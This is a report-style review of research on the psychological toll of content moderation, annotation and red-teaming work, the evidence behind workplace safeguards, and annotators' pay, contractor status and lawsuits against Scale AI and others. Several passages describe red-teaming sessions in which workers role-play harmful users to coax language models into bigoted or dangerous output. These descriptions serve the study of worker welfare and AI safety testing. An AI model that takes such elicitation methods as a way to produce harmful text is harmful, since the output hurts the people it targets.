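These accounts mostly concern pictures and video, but many annotators read text. Park and colleagues point out that hateful text does harm through its meaning rather than its appearance. Readers can also picture what they read. In the international sample, people who habitually think in mental images had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms, so text annotators with vivid imaginations might be at greater risk.

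Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has accepted that repeated exposure to details of traumatic events can cause PTSD, even through a screen, if the exposure is part of someone's job. But an annotator who grades a torture scene that a chatbot invented does not fit this definition well, because the event never happened. She could have all the symptoms and not qualify for the diagnosis, which might matter if she claims compensation. Red-teamers also risk moral injury, because they help write such scenes.

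### Does the work cause the illness?

Nearly all these studies assessed people only once, when they were already in the job. Gauthier and colleagues followed people for three months but did not assess anyone before the work began. The eleven Seattle moderators with a history of depression may have had it years before they saw their first disturbing video.

In the first survey by Spence and colleagues, long-serving moderators were no more distressed than newcomers. This could mean that the harm does not build up, or that the moderators who were suffering had quit. Such departures make the job look safer than it is, but nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, which arises when people with a grievance volunteer for surveys.

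The link between exposure and distress is weaker evidence of cause than it seems, because both surveys asked moderators how often they saw something distressing. A depressed moderator may find more things distressing, and would then report more exposure than a coworker who saw exactly the same posts. Counting the violent items in each worker's queue would solve this problem, but outside researchers generally don't have those records, which employers keep.

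Experiments show that disturbing content upsets people in the short run. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), ordinary people became more anxious and their mood got worse when they did a short moderation task with disturbing images. Case reports suggest that some moderators go on to develop full PTSD from the work. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a patient in Barcelona. Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court has also accepted that a moderator's mental illness was work-related.

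This evidence makes it very likely that disturbing content makes some workers ill, but it does not support any particular percentage. The common figures of a quarter to a half are shares of people with symptoms above a cut-off, and some of those people would have had such symptoms in any office job.

### Do the safeguards work?

Employers have plenty of safeguards to choose from, but most have little evidence behind them.

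| Safeguard | Best evidence | Did it lower distress? |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring and greyscale | Randomized experiment, 309 people | No |
| Softening hateful text | Experiment, 80 people | No |
| Imagining a protective screen | Experiment, 202 people | No |
| Pleasant videos or images in breaks | Two experiments | Yes in one, no in the other |
| Resilience training | 311 moderators, no control group | Unclear |
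| Counseling | Surveys | Mixed results |
| Support from colleagues | Surveys | People who had it were less distressed |
| Limits on exposure, rotation | Indirect evidence from surveys | No direct test |
| Screening of applicants | Recommendation or company practice | No direct test |
| Muted audio | Recommendation | No direct test |
| Care after the job ends | Recommendation | No direct test |

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. To test whether these filters help, Lewitzka and colleagues trained 309 people on rules modeled on Facebook's and had them judge 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. They randomly assigned each person to see the images in color, in greyscale or blurred. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The researchers calculated that these results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the filters had no effect than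 if they had one. The filters did not reduce intrusive memories either. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring did not help.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose the unmodified images, and those who chose a filter did no better on mood or anxiety.

Lewitzka and colleagues review some earlier tests that were more encouraging. In one, real moderators felt more positive after two weeks of viewing images in greyscale, though no less negative. But they had all worked with normal images first, so they may have felt better because they expected to. In another, people who could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive than people who saw unblurred images, while a fixed blur made no difference, so having control may help more than the blur itself. Filters are cheap and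 may suit some people, and a half-hour study of online volunteers can't rule out a benefit over months. Still, an employer should not assume that filters make its workers safe.

Text is harder to filter. Park and colleagues built a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and rewrites offensive phrases in milder language. They split 80 people into four groups and had them moderate comments for a fictional news site. The tool did not reduce fatigue or negative emotion, and accuracy stayed about the same. In interviews, though, people said it gave them time to prepare and kept them from getting used to bigoted opinions. With around 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The tool would still be little use to many annotators, because someone who has to judge a chatbot's exact words needs to read them.

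Mental tricks have done no better. Some websites advise people to imagine bulletproof glace between themselves and the screen. *No evidence of protection* tested this with 202 people and found no effect on intrusive thoughts, anxiety or mood. Showing people pleasant material during breaks has had mixed results. Park and colleagues describe one experiment in which scenery and baby animals improved the mood of people annotating videos of car accidents, and another in which cute pictures did not help people moderating racist and sexist text.

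Limits on exposure are probably the most promising safeguard, even without a trial to support them. Gauthier and colleagues recommend them, although they found that the number of hours moderators spent on disturbing content each day barely predicted symptoms. Most of their moderators already spent about four hours or less, so the study could not show what happens at eight. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends daily limits for annotators, along with opt-outs and sharing difficult tasks across a team.

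Sharing the work could spread the same harm over more people, depending on how distress rises with exposure. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators with daily exposure scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than those with weekly or monthly exposure, who scored only about 0.2 points higher than those with less. If exposure causes these differences, five annotators who each label violent text one day a week would be much better off than one who does it every day, and hardly worse off than people who rarely see it. A vendor could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning teams to different rotas.

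Counseling is the safeguard that companies mention most when critics ask how they protect workers. In the study of a single company, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. An earlier survey, *Content moderator coping strategies*, found no link between using these services and either outcome. These results may understate the benefits of counseling, because people tend to seek it when they feel bad. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so a counselor independent of the employer seems a sensible choice.

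The longest study of training followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who had regular resilience sessions during paid time (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*). Over roughly a year, their secondary traumatic stress stayed flat, at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose slightly. The study had no control group, so the effect of the sessions is unknown, and all the researchers work for TaskUs.

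Only 131 of the 311 had a final measurement. Those 131 had started with an average stress score of 20.2, so the other 180 had started at about 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too late for the last survey, and others had left or did not reply. If the people who left were the ones struggling, the average stress score stayed flat partly because they were no longer counted.

TaskUs also screens applicants with psychological tests, partly to avoid hiring people who might come to harm. Savio and colleagues did not compare screened with unscreened staff, so their study does not show whether screening prevents harm. Because the staff they studied had been screened, their results are also a poor guide to platforms that let almost anyone accept a task.

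Support from colleagues may help more than any of these programs. Most moderators in *Content moderator coping strategies* turned to colleagues to cope, and those who did were less distressed. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, people who had told fewer others about their work had worse symptoms, though distress may also make people talk less. Yet Pendse and colleagues note that many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, report that crowdworkers often do this work in isolation, without preparation or support. An employer could help at almost no cost by letting annotators discuss the work with each other and telling them what it is for. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators spent years looking at the worst of social media to train AI, and nobody told them why.

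Researchers have the least evidence about care after the job ends, because they usually lose contact with workers who leave. The Kenyan moderators are an exception. Most had lost their jobs more than a year before they filed their assessments, and according to their psychiatrist they were still ill. An annotator whose project lasts six weeks may lose access to counseling before she knows she needs it.

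## How does red-teaming affect the people who do it?

Studies of content moderators may be a poor guide to red-teamers' mental health, because moderators only judge what others made, while red-teamers invent and act out harmful scenarios themselves. Researchers have only recently begun to study red-teamers directly.

### What happens in a session

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented red-teaming projects, an early one at Anthropic. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to produce harmful text.

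A worker began by writing a short description of what she planned to try. She then talked to the model while playing someone who would want a harmful answer, such as a bigot looking for agreement. After each of her messages, she saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations took no more than four turns. At the end of each conversation, she rated how well she had done, from 0 to 4, and started on another topic. Five conversations made up one task.

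Red-teamers may have to record more than a single rating. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's outside red-teamers usually write up each finding in a set format, which may include the whole exchange, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for choosing that level. A red-teamer who has just obtained a disturbing answer may then have to reread it and explain how bad it is.

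A red-teamer who gets only polite refusals has failed to find a fault, whereas a moderator who sees only harmless content has had an easy shift. Anthropic's red-teamers considered about 35% of their attempts successful.

### The case for a separate kind of harm

Pendse and colleagues call this cycle of acting out, anticipating and documenting harm "interactional labor". They argue that it carries its own risk of moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Unlike a moderator, who can tell herself that she had nothing to do with a racist post, a red-teamer who has coaxed a racist tirade out of a model knows that it would not exist without her, and she may wonder why she was so good at eliciting it.

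Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have both done red-teaming, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that the work takes a deep emotional toll. They described remembering a gruesome image for far too long afterward. Pendse and colleagues cite their article as a source for the worry that being good at red-teaming reveals a sinister imagination.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can harm the people who do it, even though it seems to have no victim. They accept that red-teamers know they are only pretending to be bigots, that the model feels nothing as far as anyone knows, and that the purpose is to protect people. They base their argument on research into other people who took an active part in harm, or in a simulation of it.

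The strongest evidence cited that doing harm can be worse for people than seeing it comes from soldiers. Several studies found that American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had not, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had been exposed to. Believing in the cause may not be enough to prevent this, since plenty of soldiers believe in theirs. But a soldier who has killed knows that a real person is dead. That knowledge could easily be what causes the symptoms, and red-teaming involves nothing equivalent.

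Red-teamers can also be compared to slaughterhouse workers, who have high rates of depression and anxiety. Some have intrusive thoughts about the killing. But slaughterhouse workers kill real animals, often in hard and dangerous jobs that might make people unhappy even if no animals were involved.

The virtual-reality experiment addresses the objection more directly. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study, an experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks to a learner who answered questions wrongly. The volunteers did not know that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Mel Slater and colleagues repeated the study in 2006 with a computer-generated learner. Participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. So did people who communicated with her only through text, though their reactions were weaker. The text result is the most relevant here because so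 many red-teamers work by typing.

The experiment shows that knowing something is artificial doesn't fully stop the body from reacting to it. It does not show moral injury, because someone's heart can race without her feeling guilty, and a stress response in a laboratory may pass within hours. The virtual learner also appeared to suffer, whereas a red-teamer who asks for instructions for making a poison sees no one suffer. A red-teamer who gets a model to abuse an imaginary child comes closer to the experiment.

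Pendse and colleagues discuss actors mainly as a source of safeguards, but actors are probably a better comparison for red-teamers than soldiers are, because they know the part is fiction and they hurt nobody. Yet some who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees developed similar symptoms themselves, and others had nightmares about their characters' traumas. These are reports of individual cases, so they show that playing a role can affect people but not how often it does.

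Together, the analogies make moral injury in red-teamers a reasonable hypothesis, but an employer can't use them to predict whether it will affect one red-teamer in three or one in three hundred.

### Anthropic's survey

Ganguli and colleagues are often cited for the finding that red-teamers feel fine, but their published numbers come from workers who reviewed the attacks afterward rather than the red-teamers. Anthropic hired these reviewers to read a sample of 1,000 conversations, rate how well the attack had worked and label the type of harm. It sent them an optional survey about how the task had made them feel and received 49 responses from 15 people.

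The reviewers rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They reported little distress, with averages of 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Positive feelings scored higher, but the reviewers were still not very enthusiastic, with averages of 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, 1.02 for alert, 0.98 for determined and 0.92 for inspired. In written comments, some called the tasks fun and asked for more.

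Ganguli and colleagues report only that, according to surveys and informal feedback, the 324 people who carried out the attacks enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions, and they give no figures. Pendse and colleagues overlook this distinction when they write that Anthropic measured the well-being of its red-teamers.

Even for the reviewers, the survey is weak evidence that the work is safe. It went out through a chat channel the reviewers shared with Anthropic's researchers. The responses did not include names, but people who hope for more work have a reason to answer positively. Anyone who disliked the task could also stop doing it, and would then be missing from later surveys.

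### Interviews with people who do the work

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 who worked in content moderation, data labeling or red-teaming. Most were full-time employees. They report moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness in daily life.

It is hard to say how many red-teamers had these problems, because only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of them did other content work too. The average sleep rating in the survey was 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", which is not alarming, though people who worked with such content for longer without a break slept worse. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts averaged 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. The reports of guilt and intrusive thoughts outside work come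 from two survey respondents, identified by number and not by job. Pendse and colleagues present all these symptoms as findings about red-teamers, although most of the sample were moderators and labelers.

In interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. One interviewee had to study white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk. Another liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it let them think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". That remark supports the theory of interactional labor better than the evidence from veterans does. The model's answers are just as unpleasant whoever wrote the prompt, so if using someone else's prompt feels better, some of the discomfort must come from having written the prompt.

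In later workshops, 14 content workers considered a list of 11 problems that Zhang and colleagues had drawn up. Moral injury was among the three they were least willing to accept as accurate. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is stronger evidence against moral injury being a general problem in content work than against it being a problem for red-teamers.

The research on this question comes from a small group of researchers. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' study, Pendse and colleagues' paper, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay that warns companies against repeating the mistakes they made with moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite the other two works in support, but the essay offers no new data on red-teamers' health. The three works therefore do not count as independent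 confirmations.

### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

The best measurements come from South Korea. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and many people assume that anyone who went to one is less able. The researchers asked 20 participants to spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to express this prejudice.

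Of the 117 people who showed interest, seven had signs of hyperarousal on a trauma questionnaire, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness. Kim and colleagues excluded them and told them where to find counseling. That was sensible, but the study therefore leaves out the people most likely to react badly.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. They filled in psychological questionnaires just before and just after the task:

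| Measure | Change | t | p | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 4.81 | < 0.001 | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 4.45 | < 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 3.17 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 2.10 | 0.049 | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | 1.21 | 0.241 | 0.27 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | 0.38 | 0.708 | 0.08 |

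The table leaves out minus signs, and the last two effect sizes follow from the t values. The effect size here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person, so it shows how consistent a change was, not how large it was on the questionnaire. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people became more distressed, though perhaps only slightly. The fall in esteem for one's group is much less certain, because with six outcomes, a p-value of 0.049 could easily arise by chance.

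Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that life might not turn out well. One person stopped ten minutes early. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed that they could not continue.

In interviews, many participants also said they felt a greater sense of agency. They had thought of AI as something that helps people, but discovered how easily they could get it to give prejudiced answers. Some said they would trust it less or wanted to warn others, especially children. Even when the answers hurt, they were proud that their experience of discrimination had made them good at the task.

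Kim and colleagues call this empowerment, but they did not measure it with a questionnaire. The researchers asked about it themselves, just after telling participants that red-teaming helps make AI safer, so participants may have felt it would be impolite to disagree. Neither self-esteem nor positive feelings rose. The participants may well have gained something, such as a better understanding of chatbots, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the distress.

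Much of the hurt came from what the models said about people like the participants. People who only read the same answers might have felt it too, but the study had no comparison group of readers. Two cases fit interactional labor better because the participants were upset by what they themselves had written. One felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination to make the prompts work. The other never got a chatbot to agree that students like him were inferior, but he felt ashamed because the task required him to try.

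### Why the results differ

Differences in pay probably don't explain why Anthropic's workers seemed happier than the Korean participants. Anthropic paid most of its attackers $7.50 to $9.50 per task, and they could finish at least two tasks an hour, for at least $15 to $19 an hour. It paid reviewers at least $20 an hour. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. These rates are similar, though the same money buys more in some places than in others.

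The length of the work does not explain it either. About 50 people made 80% of Anthropic's attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each. At ten conversations an hour, that is about 60 hours of work, compared with 45 minutes in Korea. Time may matter more for the people in Zhang and colleagues' study, where red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content and more than half of all respondents had been in their roles for at least two years.

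The amount of choice people had is a better explanation. Anthropic encouraged its attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and did not require any topic, so a worker who found jokes about her religion upsetting could work on something else, such as tax fraud. Reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it. The Korean participants had volunteered and could stop at any time with full pay, but the only topic on offer was a prejudice that had already hurt them. A company's own employees may have even less choice because, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, they may not be in a position to refuse a red-teaming request.

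Anthropic's workers could also leave. Those who hated the work presumably did a few tasks and stopped, so the 50 who did most of it were probably people it suited. People who depend on a salary can't quit as easily, so a survey about their sleep is more likely to include those who hate the work.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared people's distress before and after the task, which can reveal even a small rise. Anthropic asked how reviewers felt only afterward, so someone who went from calm to slightly upset would have been recorded only as slightly upset.

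Anthropic considered reviewing conversations potentially riskier than writing the attacks, because reviewers saw harmful conversations they had not helped write. Pendse and colleagues' theory of interactional labor predicts the opposite. Anthropic had both attackers and reviewers, so it could have tested these views by asking everyone the same questions and publishing the answers. A better experiment would randomly assign some people to write prompts and others to read the resulting conversations. If the writers felt more guilt a month later, that would support the theory, which now lacks such evidence.

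### Untested safeguards

Pendse and colleagues borrow several safeguards from other professions. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of a part after a performance. A red-teamer might do this by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside her, or by using a different account and chat program for attacks than for talking to colleagues. Actors also hold debriefings to discuss how a role made them feel. Nobody has tested whether either practice protects red-teamers.

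The evidence for peer support is slightly stronger, since moderators who talk to their colleagues tend to be less distressed. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former red-teamers to support others. Non-disclosure agreements are an obstacle, but they may cover only the flaws that people find and not how finding them felt. If so, red-teamers from rival companies could meet to talk about their feelings without revealing the flaws. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that group sessions were helpful because the others were having similar experiences. But only five of the nine red-teamers in the survey had used the professional support available to them, and another interviewee said that well-being sessions were not for vendors' staff.

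That exclusion is one reason Pendse and colleagues also recommend secure employment, which would give contractors health benefits and make it safer for them to complain. This recommendation makes sense whether or not red-teamers suffer moral injury, because anyone who becomes ill needs treatment. But secure employment is unlikely to be enough, since more than three quarters of Zhang and colleagues' survey respondents were full-time employees, and some of those employees still had intrusive thoughts. No study has compared employed red-teamers with contractors.

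Kim and colleagues used more protections than any of the other projects. They screened and warned applicants, had researchers trained in counseling psychology watch for distress, offered a five-minute breathing exercise, and held a debriefing. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers did no long-term follow-up and did not test any of the protections separately. Participants also filled in the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so the scores don't measure whether those two helped. Kim and colleagues now suggest also counting a model's good answers as achievements, so that red-teamers don't have to hope the model will insult them.

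Ahmad and colleagues, who set out OpenAI's position, acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalized groups. They call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial". This is general advice to anyone who runs a red team. They do not say how many counseling sessions OpenAI offers its outside red-teamers, what it pays them, or whether support continues after a project ends, and they give no data on whether such measures work. They also expect automated red-teaming to reduce the time people spend on unpleasant material, while Pendse and colleagues worry that it will leave people with the most disturbing cases.

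The prepared list of prompts may be the easiest safeguard to test. A company could give half of its red-teamers prompts that other people wrote, let the rest write their own, and compare how the two groups feel after a few weeks. Someone would still have to write the list, and a team that used only old prompts would miss new faults. But if writing the prompts is what harms people, taking turns writing them would spread the burden.

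Most of these measures require an employer, or at least an organizer who keeps in touch. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading chatbots misbehave, and according to Gillespie and colleagues, the organizers opened the event to novices, including children. A few minutes of this probably does most people no harm. But a volunteer who is upset by it has no team to debrief with, and the companies whose models she tested may never find out.

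## How are feedback givers paid and employed, and which labor rules protect them?

Sick pay, treatment and a team to talk to usually come with a job, but many feedback givers are not legally employees. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, looked at 30 data vendors that work for big technology companies. Some, such as Appen, Telus Digital and Sama, are outsourcing firms, while others, such as Scale AI, Mercor and Clickworker, run platforms. SOMO linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each, so two people who rate the same chatbot may work on very different terms.

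### Piece rates and unpaid hours

On a platform, clients post tasks in bulk and workers choose among them. The platform pays workers the client's price minus its own fee, as the investor coalition ICCR explains in *Exploitation of Data Workers*. Under this piece rate, workers earn less per hour when an instruction is confusing or a web page is slow.

Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who lives in Colombia, works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At those rates, she would have to finish between 20 and 100 tasks an hour to make $5. Rojas describes her case in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an AFP investigation that Dawn also published, and reports that Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays about one cent for some tasks that can take hours. Scale AI says that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country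 where it operates. A one-cent task that takes hours can't meet that standard anywhere, so the company may be describing typical rates and the workers the worst ones.

The most detailed U.S. figures come from the Communications Workers of America study, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity helped produce. The researchers surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid.

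| Term of work | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay while no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Receive no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| Have had their access suspended | 31% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Get no mental health support from their employer | 62% |

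Unpaid waiting can lower real hourly pay a lot. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their real hourly pay, and 73% of them believed they had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who make this calculation probably already suspect that something is wrong, so the percentage is weak evidence about everyone else.

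The whole sample has a similar problem, because the researchers tested the questionnaire on union members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, which would attract people with complaints. The largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The 23% with health insurance is therefore a poor estimate for American annotators as a whole. But the study shows that these terms exist at several large vendors, including for formal employees, who made up about four fifths of the respondents.

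Workers can also lose pay because of time limits. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. If he took ten minutes, he said, he got paid for five. A former Outlier worker said that red-teamers had two hours per task to make the model misbehave, and got nothing if they failed. That rule could harm workers' health as well as their income, because someone 90 minutes into a disturbing exchange has a strong financial reason to come up with something more disturbing.

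Workers can also lose access altogether. Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. The Outlier worker was suspended for three months for violating "community guidelines" and got what looked like a template reply when they asked why. A friendly manager eventually restored the account, which made the worker suspect that software had flagged it by mistake. The problem seems common across platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers had lost access to an app at least once because of an algorithm. The companies later cleared almost half of them.

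Workers may also not be paid for work they have already done. Fuentes told Rojas that one company failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. She couldn't name the company because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. In Kenya, annotators say Remotasks cut them off in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Its parent company says it closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for every completed task.

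### Better-paid work, and why people stay

As models improve, developers need people who can judge an answer in organic chemistry or write one in Malay. Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for such experts. At $40 an hour and the median US workweek of 29 paid hours, a full year of work would pay about $60,000, but few projects last a year.

Workers hired for their expertise may not be given expert work. One respondent with a PhD told the Communications Workers of America researchers that her vendor had recruited biologists but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Independent contractors in the survey earned a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees and $21 for full-time ones. But American contractors must also pay the employer's half of payroll tax, which takes roughly another 7% of their earnings, and 56% of the contractors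 surveyed were not paid for training.

Many respondents still wanted to keep these jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, and 34% had a disability. One rater had left an on-campus job after catching COVID three times, with worse long-term symptoms each time. Others fitted the work around small children, or had made friends with colleagues they knew only online. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that, in a European survey of more than 5,000 platform data workers, many were highly educated but had trouble getting other work, such as migrants and people who care for relatives.

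The law lets employers offer employees flexible work, though platforms often say that flexibility depends on contractor status. Employees can work at home at midnight if their employer allows it, and many of the part-time employees in the American survey set their own schedules. But the companies' argument has some merit. Each employee brings fixed costs, such as payroll administration and insurance, so a vendor that had to employ everyone would probably hire fewer people for more hours each. A parent who wants at most four hours of work a week might then get none.

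### Applying California's ABC test

California law presumes that a worker is an employee. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, from the employment law firm King & Siegel, explains that a company must prove three things, known as the ABC test, to treat a worker as an independent contractor. An annotator in Oakland who ranks chatbot answers at home for a data vendor, for about 20 hours a week, would therefore be presumed an employee unless the vendor proved all three.

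**Part A** of the test requires that she be free from the company's control, both under her contract and in how she actually works. The vendor can point out that she picks her hours and can turn down tasks, but it also writes the instructions, sets the rate and the time limit, checks her answers and can move her to another project. The vendor would probably lose on this point, though a platform that only introduced clients to freelancers might win.

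**B: Her work is outside the company's usual business.** A data vendor would have the most trouble showing this, because it sells labeled data and she labels data. The vendor could argue that its business is really software that connects clients with workers, but that would be hard to reconcile with a contract promising a developer 10,000 finished comparisons. A bakery that paid her to fix its sink would easily meet this condition, because plumbing isn't part of its usual business.

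**C. She has an established business of her own in the same kind of work.** Signing up with three platforms is probably not enough, because she has no clients of her own and doesn't set her prices. A chemist with a consulting practice would come closer.

The company has to prove all three, so even the chemist would be an employee if the vendor failed to prove B. California exempts some freelance professionals, including writers and translators, from this test. A vendor might try to use that exemption for people who write example answers, but one condition is that workers can set or negotiate their own rates, which platforms rarely allow.

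Employee status would give the annotator a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and reimbursement for her work expenses. It would not limit how much violent text she reads in a day. The test also doesn't help someone in Texas, since most states and the federal government use looser tests that weigh several factors and don't presume that the worker is an employee.

### McKinney v. Scale AI

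Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI "Contributor" (the company's term), relied on this test in a class action he filed in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives, including Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive. He alleged that Scale monitored workers' screens, cut their pay when a task took longer than estimated, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. He argued that these practices made them employees and that Scale had wrongly treated them as contractors.

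Scale denies liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the claims after mediation by a retired judge. The settlement covers everyone who worked as a Contributor for Scale, for Smart Ecosystem or through HireArt while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. King & Siegel, which represents workers in similar cases, reports that the court has given preliminary approval. That lets the parties notify the workers, who can object or opt out before the judge decides on final approval. Nobody appears to have reported final approval by early December 2026.

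If 10,000 people share the fund, each gets an average of $1,250 before lawyers' fees. That could be fair for someone who did a few weekends of unpaid training, but very little for someone who worked full time for two years. The settlement also leaves open whether Scale's annotators are employees, and no court has decided that they are.

Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit* describes an October 2026 settlement with California officials that is almost 22 times as large as Scale's, though Lyft has far more drivers in the state than Scale is likely to have annotators. A smaller case may be more useful to annotators. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reports that a gig staffing company agreed to pay $2.3 million and treat all its Californian workers as employees to end a lawsuit by the city of San Francisco. A public authority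 can insist on a change like that, while private plaintiffs with modest individual claims have more reason to accept money instead.

The Department of Labor had been investigating Scale AI, HireArt and Upwork since at least August 2024 for possible violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day* reports that the department dropped the investigation on May 9, 2025, and connects the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement of the rules on contract work. The decision does not clear the companies, but it leaves annotators outside California to find their own lawyers.

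Chloe Agape of New York sued Scale and HireArt that same day. She had started as a contractor in November 2023, moved to an hourly job the following March and to a salaried one in June, and says she did similar work throughout. She alleges that even as an employee she got no meal or rest breaks and wasn't paid for meetings or for work beyond a task's time limit. If she is right, becoming an employee gave her rights that she had to sue to enforce. A Scale spokesperson replied that the company works hard to pay contributors fairly and would fight inaccurate claims.

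Surge AI, a data vendor that works with Anthropic, faces a lawsuit much like McKinney's. Workers filed a class action in San Francisco in May 2025, alleging that Surge misclassified them as contractors and so avoided paying for training and other time. A ruling against Surge would matter more to annotators than the Scale settlement does, because other courts could follow it.

### Suing over psychological injury

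In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI in a federal court in California over psychological harm (*Schuster v. Scale AI*). They say that Scale had them write and review prompts on suicide, child sexual abuse and violence, sometimes in conversations with a model that lasted for hours, and that they developed depression, anxiety and PTSD. They also allege moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the further harm people can suffer when an organization they depend on fails to protect them. The National Law Review's *Tasked with Troubling Content* (2025) lists their legal claims as negligence and breaches of California's unfair competition law. Scale says it warns workers, lets them stop and offers them support. The case was pending in August 2025, and no court seems to have ruled on the merits since.

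To prove negligence, the plaintiffs will have to show that Scale owed them a duty of care, that it took too few precautions, and that this caused their illness. Causation may be the hardest to prove, because most studies of this kind of work have no measurements from before people started, and a defense lawyer can ask each plaintiff about earlier episodes of depression. Differing medical histories also make a class action harder, since a judge has to find that the members' claims have enough in common.

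Control could become an issue if annotators sue the AI developer as well as the vendor. Two moderators who worked for outside firms sued TikTok in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and in the *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the judge treated TikTok's control as the main question. The Kenyan courts face much the same question about Meta.

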